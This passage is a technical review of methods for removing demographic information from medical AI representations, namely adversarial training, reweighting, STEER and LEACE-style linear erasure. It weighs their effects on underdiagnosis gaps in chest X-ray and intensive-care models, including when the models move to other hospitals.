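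Age is a difficult case because it can cause disease. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) generated chest X-rays for different ages, sexes and races, and assumed that age affects whether a patient has fluid around the lungs. Making a patient older in the image can therefore add fluid, and a good model should then change its prediction.

*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* assumes that each image results from self-reported race and other factors independent of race, such as anatomy and imaging conditions. That assumption is doubtful. In the heart MRI study described earlier, most of the signal for race came from outside the heart, probably in part from body fat, and in chest X-rays the patient's position helps reveal race. The paper itself defines race as a social, political and legal construct, and no particular change to an image corresponds to changing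 such a category.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) added generated images to a classifier's training data to weaken a link between sex and disease. How much this narrowed the gap between age groups depended on how the researchers let other characteristics change with the one they altered, and nobody can check which generated image is right.

### The case for removing demographic information

A head can't discriminate based on information that the representation doesn't contain. This is a strong reason to want marginal invariance in an encoder that outside developers use through an API, because the encoder's owner can't inspect every head they build. Marginal invariance would guarantee demographic parity for all those heads if each uses a single threshold and receives no other patient data. Class-conditional invariance offers less protection because it applies only to the diagnosis used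 to define it. For example, a representation that is invariant given pneumonia may not be invariant given heart failure.

Removing demographic information may also help when a model moves to another hospital, where the links between demographics and disease may differ. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version of the 2024 study that linked encoding to larger gaps. It reports on 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, and tested on five other X-ray datasets. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on the other datasets.

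They then compared ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller average gaps on the other datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is smaller than 42 results per method could produce, so it probably comes from resampled data and overstates the evidence. The chosen models still encoded some demographic information, so the result is better evidence for reducing it than for eliminating it.

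Marginal invariance can disappear at a new hospital. Suppose the representation depends only on the disease. Its distribution is the same in both groups at a hospital where 20% of each group is ill, but differs between them at a hospital where 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change, as long as the distributions of images from ill patients and from healthy patients stay the same within each group.

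The recorded prevalence may also be wrong. Suppose 30% of both groups are ill, but doctors diagnosed every ill patient in group A and only a third of those in group B. The records would again show 30% and 10%. If a model flagged 30% of each group, at least 200 per 1,000 patients in group B would count as false alarms according to the records, but these could all be ill patients whom doctors missed. In that case, Zhao and Gordon's bound measures disagreement with biased records, not harm to patients. Demographic parity doesn't ensure that the model finds the missed patients, though, because flagging 200 healthy people instead would also satisfy it.

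### Deciding which differences to keep

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) describe three ways groups can differ in medical data. For each, they give one example of a difference that a model should reflect and one of a difference that researchers should correct.

| What differs between groups | Difference to keep | Difference to correct |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics affects which patients appear in the data |
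| How the disease looks | Breast density makes breast cancer look different in men and women | Some areas refer patients for ultrasound at a different stage of disease |
| How patients are labelled | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | A labelling program works less well on reports in one language |

The two examples in each row can produce identical patterns in the data, so no statistical test on the dataset can tell them apart. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a hospital without the suspected bias and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Answering this question requires medical knowledge and a judgement about what is fair.

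Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a result about marginal invariance, the requirement that a representation contain no demographic information. If a model's test data come from the same distribution as its training data, enforcing this requirement either removes information that helps predict the label or changes nothing, because an ordinary model would not have encoded demographic information that doesn't help.

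The last step assumes an ideal model that encodes only the information its task requires. Real encoders don't meet that assumption, since even one with random weights carries some information about race. Removing information the task doesn't require could therefore be harmless, although the proof rules out harmless removal for an ideal model.

Removing demographic information can improve accuracy when the training data contain a bias that is absent at deployment, but the benefit depends on the type of bias. In the 2024 experiments, which added artificial biases to medical images, removal helped most when the disease looked different in one group and the groups were easy to tell apart. It did little for differences in prevalence or labelling. *No Fair Lunch* had suggested nearly the opposite, that removal might suit unfair differences in prevalence and was less likely to suit differences in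 how a disease looks.

### The premises on each side

The case against invariance is strongest when the recorded diagnoses are accurate and the differences between groups will persist wherever hospitals use the model. It also depends on valuing accuracy and calibration more than flagging equal shares of each group. Petersen and colleagues accept that equal shares may be a reasonable goal when a hospital distributes a scarce resource.

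Supporters of invariance need to show that the differences between demographic groups result from bias or will disappear at deployment, and that a method can remove the demographic signal without removing signs of disease. To guarantee that no head can discriminate, the method must also remove all of the demographic signal, including any nonlinear part.

Reducing the demographic information in a representation requires weaker assumptions to justify than removing it entirely. Petersen and colleagues accept that a reduction may help when a model encodes a group more strongly than its task requires. Parikh and colleagues found some support for this on CheXpert, where partly removing information about sex lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 and narrowed the gaps in error rates between women and men, but made calibration less equal.

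## How can demographic information be removed, and what does removal change?

Researchers can remove demographic information while training an encoder, or erase it from finished embeddings. Both approaches have narrowed the gaps between groups of X-ray patients in how often disease is missed. However, a neural network can often still recover the demographic attribute, and a model that is fair at one hospital may not be at another.

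### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which FairPol also uses, sets the encoder against a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the patient's group from the representation. If f is the encoder, h the disease head and g the adversary, training solves

min over f and h, max over g, of [disease error(f, h) − λ × group error(f, g)],

where λ sets how much weight the encoder puts on hiding the group. Each round of training has four steps:

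1. The encoder turns a batch of X-rays into representations.
2. The adversary predicts each patient's group and adjusts its weights to reduce its error.
3. The disease head adjusts its weights to reduce the disease error.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the disease error and increase the adversary's error.

For two equally large groups, an adversary that gives every patient a 50% chance of belonging to each has a cross-entropy error of ln 2, or 0.693. If the best possible adversary can't get below that, the representation contains no information about the group. But a high error during training doesn't prove this, because the adversary may not have adapted to the encoder's latest changes. Suppose it has learned that a high value of one number indicates a woman. If the encoder reverses the sign of that number, the adversary will be wrong until it relearns the pattern. Researchers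 therefore need to train a new probe after the encoder is finished. In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, the attribute could still be recovered after adversarial removal.

Yang and colleagues included two adversarial methods in their 2024 comparison of X-ray models. DANN is designed to hide the demographic group across all patients (marginal invariance), and CDANN to hide it among patients with the same diagnosis (class-conditional invariance). With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. DANN closed this gap with a similar AUROC, as did GroupDRO, which puts more weight on the group with the worst results.

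Among models that predict "No Finding", those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration (correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race) and lower F1 scores.

Jones and colleagues, however, cite four benchmark studies in which methods that remove demographic information consistently did worse than ordinary training or other corrections when the test data resembled the training data. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose models. Yang and colleagues trained each method with 12 different settings and highlighted the models with the best balance of fairness and accuracy, so the highlighted results show what a method can achieve rather than how it typically performs.

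### The Fair Patient Model

The Fair Patient Model doesn't try to hide gender. Sivarajkumar and colleagues instead changed how much each patient counts when the autoencoder learns to reconstruct hospital records. The training error is

(1/n) Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖², with wᵢ = 1 / frequency of patient i's gender,

where xᵢ is the patient's record, xᵢ′ is the reconstruction and n is the number of patients. Their MIMIC-III sample had 15,350 women and 20,001 men, so an error on a woman's record counts 1.3 times as much as one on a man's, and the two groups have equal total weight. Nothing in this formula penalises the encoder for encoding gender.

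They then trained classifiers to predict death from the representations. The table compares the ordinary autoencoder with the Fair Patient Model (FPM). The first two columns of results give the share of men predicted to die divided by the share of women, so 1 means equal shares. The next two give the difference between women and men in the share of deaths that the classifier missed.

| Death within | Share of men ÷ women: ordinary | Share of men ÷ women: FPM | Difference in missed deaths: ordinary | Difference in missed deaths: FPM | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: FPM |
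|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.17 | 1.16 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| 60 days | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.246 | 0.009 | 0.618 | 0.658 |
| 90 days | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.103 | 0.034 | 0.677 | 0.690 |

The Fair Patient Model was closer to equality in six of these eight comparisons and in all four comparisons on a third measure, the equalized odds ratio. That measure multiplies the ratio of false positive rates by the ratio of false negative rates, so opposite disparities can cancel out. If men had twice the false positive rate of women but half the false negative rate, the result would be 1, the value that indicates perfect equality.

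The fairness results may also be unstable. About 84.0% of the patients survived for 30 days, and both classifiers were 83.8% accurate, so predicting survival for everyone would have been about as accurate. The classifiers therefore probably predicted few deaths, in which case a small number of patients could change the ratios greatly. A change in a weight of only 1.3 also seems too small to explain a jump from 0.17 to 1.16.

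Sivarajkumar and colleagues tested only gender, recorded as male or female. The same formula could give more weight to a small racial group or to the oldest patients, but there is no evidence yet that it would make predictions fairer for them.

### Separating static information with STEER

Vital signs and laboratory results also reveal demographics. One remedy is to confine this information to a separate part of the representation. Liao and Voldman (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, first measured how much demographic information there was to separate. They trained models to predict either death in hospital or the SOFA severity score from 108 time-varying measurements, using 38,766 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. The models did not receive the patient's age, sex or race.

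They then trained new classifiers to predict those attributes from the original measurements and from the models' hidden layers. The race classifiers covered only Black and White patients, and the age classifiers predicted whether a patient was above or below the median age of 67. The table gives the AUROC, with ranges covering nine models. The last column shows results for the same models and classifiers on the multi-hospital eICU database, without retraining.

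| Attribute | Original measurements | Hidden layers | Hidden layers, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
| Race | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |

The hidden layers kept most of the demographic information that the measurements contained, whichever outcome the model was trained to predict. Adding age, sex, race and 15 existing illnesses as inputs didn't improve predictions of the SOFA score. Liao and Voldman take this as further evidence that the measurements already contain the information, but it could also mean that these variables don't help to predict SOFA.

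STEER splits the representation into two parts. The sensitive part, b, is meant to hold the demographic information, and the other part, z, everything else. Training maximises

(β/T) × reconstruction term + α × log p(a | b) − γ × dependence(z, b) − θ × clinical error,

where a is the demographic attribute, T is the length of the record, and the Greek letters set the weight of each term. The first term is the standard objective of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. The second rewards b for predicting the attribute, and the last penalises errors in predicting the SOFA score from z. To estimate the dependence between z and b, an adversary learns to tell real pairs of z and b from pairs whose parts vary independently. If it can't, b reveals nothing about z.

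After training, a hospital can discard b and give only z to its prediction models. Separating one attribute at a time raised the typical error in the SOFA score from 1.69 points to between 1.73 and 1.76. Separating all three at once raised it to at least 1.90.

In STEER, z is free of the attribute only if b, the sensitive part, has captured all of it. But b predicted race with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.833 for the original measurements, so some information about race may remain in z. A probe trained to predict race from z would test this, but the main results don't include one. They also don't compare prediction accuracy across groups, so STEER's effect on fairness is unknown.

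### Erasing linear information with LEACE

All three methods above require training an encoder. A hospital that receives embeddings from an outside company can't do that, but it can transform the embeddings. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, gives a formula for removing everything a linear classifier can learn about an attribute while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

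r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here x is a patient's embedding and μ is the average embedding over all patients. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening, and W⁺ reverses it. P keeps only the directions in which the group averages differ.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. Across all patients, they are uncorrelated and have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. Half of the patients are women, with an average embedding of (1, 0.5), and half are men, with an average of (−1, −0.5). The table shows the formula applied to both averages and one patient.

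| Step | Women's average | Men's average | One patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Whiten (halve the first number) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| Keep the part along the line between the averages | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Reverse the whitening | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (2.5, 1.25) |
| Subtract the result from the original | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) |

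Both groups now have the same average. Subtracting the component along the line between the original averages, without whitening, would also make the averages equal, but it would change the embeddings more. In this example, the mean squared change is 2.5 with LEACE and 3.4 without whitening.

Erasure removes one dimension from the embeddings in the example, leaving them all on a single line. Erasing sex from a real embedding of 768 numbers would remove one dimension, and erasing an attribute with several groups would remove a few.

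A linear classifier can't learn anything about a demographic attribute from patient embeddings if every group has the same average embedding. A linear score is a weighted sum, so a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. For the usual measures of error, a linear classifier can't do better than it would if each patient's embedding were replaced by their group's average. When those averages are equal, it can't do better than giving everyone the same score. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that linear classifiers can learn something about the attribute whenever the averages differ.

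LEACE uses the recorded attribute, such as race or sex, only to calculate the transformation. It then applies the same transformation to every patient, including those whose attribute is unknown. The residualization that Kim and colleagues used requires each patient's recorded attribute.

### What a nonlinear classifier can recover

Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. If one number in a representation is always 0 for men, but is 1 for half of women and −1 for the other half, both groups average 0. A small neural network can still separate them by squaring the number.

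Something similar happens in real embeddings. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase age, race and sex together from CheXpert embeddings, then trained new probes. The table gives the AUROC of a neural-network probe before and after erasure.

| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

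Erasure removed much of the information about age and race, but probes could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost as well as before. Even a linear probe could predict sex to some extent. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they calculated the transformation from individual X-rays, while the probes used each patient's average over several X-rays.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the transformation. In a new sample, the group averages will differ slightly by chance, and the differences will be larger when the embeddings have many dimensions and the original sample was small.

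### Erasure and missed disease in chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari tested whether erasure made disease predictions fairer. They trained neural-network heads on the original and the erased embeddings, set the classification thresholds using separate patients, and compared underdiagnosis rates. The table gives the gap in these rates between each age group and patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group, and between Black and White patients. A positive gap means the model more often classified ill patients in the named group as healthy.

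| Group | BiomedCLIP: original | BiomedCLIP: erased | RAD-DINO: original | RAD-DINO: erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 | 0.035 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the gap fell by about two thirds with BiomedCLIP and by a quarter with RAD-DINO. The difference may be because a neural network could still recover more information about age from RAD-DINO's erased embeddings than from BiomedCLIP's, though two encoders are too few to establish this. AUROC for disease fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

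The effect of erasure on the Black–White gap is uncertain. The gap roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO. Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP model missed disease slightly less often in the oldest patients than in those aged 60 to 80, and afterwards slightly more often. Gaps between women and men were near zero throughout.

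These figures are averages over three runs. With BiomedCLIP, the drop for patients under 40 was 0.113 (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.153), and it occurred in every run. But each run divided the same 15,000 patients differently, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary with other patients. The researchers also used the test patients to calculate the erasure, which a hospital couldn't do with future patients.

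They did not test how erasure affects fairness in their second dataset, the NIH's ChestX-ray14, where they describe the gaps as small and the pattern as different. Part of that difference comes from the choice of reference group. The largest group there was aged 40 to 60, and patients aged 60 to 80 had an underdiagnosis rate 0.057 to 0.098 lower. In CheXpert, the older group's rate was also lower, by a similar amount. ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, so it can't be used to settle the result for race.

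Askari and Golnari also measured another privacy risk, that an attacker could tell whether a patient's X-rays had been used to train the head. Erasure did not reduce this risk. For the neural-network head on RAD-DINO, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Training the head for 5 rounds instead of 30 lowered the AUROC to about 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Why the two kinds of linear erasure conflict

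LEACE equalises the groups' average embeddings over all patients. A hospital might instead want equal averages among patients with the same diagnosis, to prevent what He and colleagues call conditional leakage. They prove that an embedding can't meet both requirements if the disease is more common in one group and the average embedding still differs between ill and healthy patients.

Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have pneumonia, and a linear score averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy patients in both groups. The average score reveals nothing about the group once the diagnosis is known. Over all patients, however, it is 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B. LEACE doesn't allow any linear score to have different averages in the two groups, so the score must change in at least one of these ways:

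- It stops separating ill patients from healthy ones.
- It becomes lower in group A than in group B among patients with the same diagnosis.
- It separates ill patients from healthy ones less strongly in group A than in group B.

The first makes the score useless for diagnosis. The other two create a difference between patients with the same diagnosis, which is conditional leakage. If the score separates ill from healthy patients by the same amount d in both groups, the shift between the groups is

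average in A − average in B, at the same diagnosis = −βd,

where β is the difference in disease rates. Here β is 0.2 and d is 1, so patients in group A score 0.2 lower than equally ill patients in group B.

This could explain why the gap for the oldest patients changed sign. If they are ill more often, equalising the average scores pushes their disease scores below those of younger patients with the same diagnosis, so the model misses more disease among them. For patients under 40, the same process would raise disease scores, which would reduce missed disease but cause more false alarms. The proof covers linear scores, but the reported gaps come from neural-network heads.

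### Erasure within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose a version called TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) that aims for equal averages within each diagnosis. It works in four steps:

1. Among healthy patients, find the direction in which the two groups' averages differ.
2. Do the same among ill patients.
3. Whiten the embeddings and remove both directions.
4. Reverse the whitening.

In the pneumonia example, the score can keep its averages of 1 and 0 and its overall averages of 0.3 and 0.1. Calculating the transformation requires the diagnosis and group of every patient in the sample, but applying it to new patients requires neither. The transformation is a linear version of class-conditional invariance, so the diagnosis can still help predict the group.

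The medical test concerned chest tubes, not demographics. He and colleagues used the New Zealand X-rays described earlier, in which most images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings.

| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a pneumothorax, neural-network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
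| Detect a tube given the diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect a tube given the diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly reduced the accuracy of the linear head, and TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss. Both methods hid the tube about equally well from someone who knew the diagnosis, but neither hid it well from a neural network. LEACE also made the linear head worse at detecting a pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in those without one, as the theorem predicts.

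The benefit would probably be smaller for race. In another test by He and colleagues, on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE clearly improved on LEACE only in the one-third of pairs with the strongest links (β above 0.11). Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, the rate of fluid around the lungs differed by 0.11 between White and Black patients, right at that boundary. Age groups can differ more, so they would be a better test.

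Subtracting group averages can make an attribute easier to detect. He et al. tested orthogonalization, which works much like residualization. Afterward, a neural-network probe detected the tube, given the diagnosis, better than it had from the original embeddings, with an AUROC 0.07 to 0.14 higher depending on the encoder. The overall difference between images with and without a tube consists largely of signs of a pneumothorax. Subtracting it shifts every image with a tube in the same direction, whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax, so the probe can detect the tube from the shift.

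### Do the gains survive in a new hospital?

The best evidence on this question comes from Yang and colleagues' tests outside Boston. Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere were negatively correlated in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was −0.50 for air trapped around the lung and combined sex and race, and 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. Three more combinations had positive correlations below 0.5, so a small gap in Boston reliably predicted a small gap elsewhere in only about half of the combinations.

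Adversarial removal did better than the alternatives on average. For each training method, Yang and colleagues took the model with the smallest gap on the Boston data, among those with acceptable accuracy. They then compared its gap on the new data with the smallest gap any model achieved there. DANN, an adversarial method, came closest to that minimum when averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. This supports removing demographic information when a model will move between hospitals, though it doesn't guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

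Three features of the test limit what it can show:

- Of the five outside datasets, only CheXpert records race. The evidence on racial gaps therefore comes from a single new hospital.
- Two of the other datasets come from the same place, Bethesda in Maryland, so the 42 results are not independent.
- The researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset. A hospital that kept the Boston threshold could see different gaps.

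A gap can also appear at a new hospital when there was almost none at the original one. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary "No Finding" model on CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford, where its underdiagnosis rates for women and men were almost equal. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Removing information about sex at Stanford might not have prevented this, because the study didn't identify why the model performed worse on women's X-rays from Boston.

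Sutariya and Petersen's cropping and masking experiment, which also tested Boston models at Stanford, only weakly supports removal, because removing more racial information didn't reliably narrow the gap.

LEACE has not had a comparable test on demographics, because Askari and Golnari calculated and evaluated their erasure on the same Stanford patients. The transformation removes the directions in which the groups' averages differed in the original data. It could fail at another hospital, where different machines or a different mix of illnesses may make the averages differ in other directions. Recalculating the transformation on local patients would solve this, but it requires enough patients in each group with a recorded attribute.

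### Why linear removal left gaps unchanged in another study

When Kim and colleagues removed linear demographic information, the gaps between groups barely changed. This is most likely because they measured gaps in AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured missed disease at a threshold.

Suppose a model's disease scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Among patients under 40, the average is 0 for the healthy and 1 for the ill. Among older patients, both averages are 1 point higher. The model flags scores above 1, so it detects 50% of ill patients in the younger group and 84% in the older group.

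If half of each group is ill, the groups' average scores are 0.5 and 1.5. Moving each group's scores half a point towards the other's makes the averages equal. The share of disease detected is then 69% in both groups, whereas before it differed by 34 percentage points. The AUROC within each group stays at 0.76, so a study that measured only that would miss the change in detection.

If 50% of older patients but only 20% of younger ones are ill, the averages are 1.5 and 0.2. Equalising them moves each group by 0.65 points, which is too far. The model then detects 74% of disease in younger patients and 64% in older ones, so the gap reverses, as it did for the oldest patients in CheXpert. In this example, erasure has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group, but without anyone choosing the thresholds.

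Other differences between the two studies could contribute to their disagreement. Kim and colleagues used linear heads and data from Boston, while the underdiagnosis results come from neural-network heads and data from Stanford. One study removed demographic information with residualization and the other with LEACE. Neither reported both measures after removal. Applying both methods to the same embeddings and comparing AUROC, missed disease and false alarms in each group would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

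The results also relate to different research goals. Jones and colleagues distinguish research that tries to equalize a measure across groups from research that seeks the best possible performance for each group. Linear removal can help equalize a measure by shifting scores, as it did for younger patients at Stanford. It doesn't achieve the best performance for a group if the model still ranks patients in that group poorly, and the almost unchanged AUROC gaps in Boston suggest that removal does little to improve ranking.
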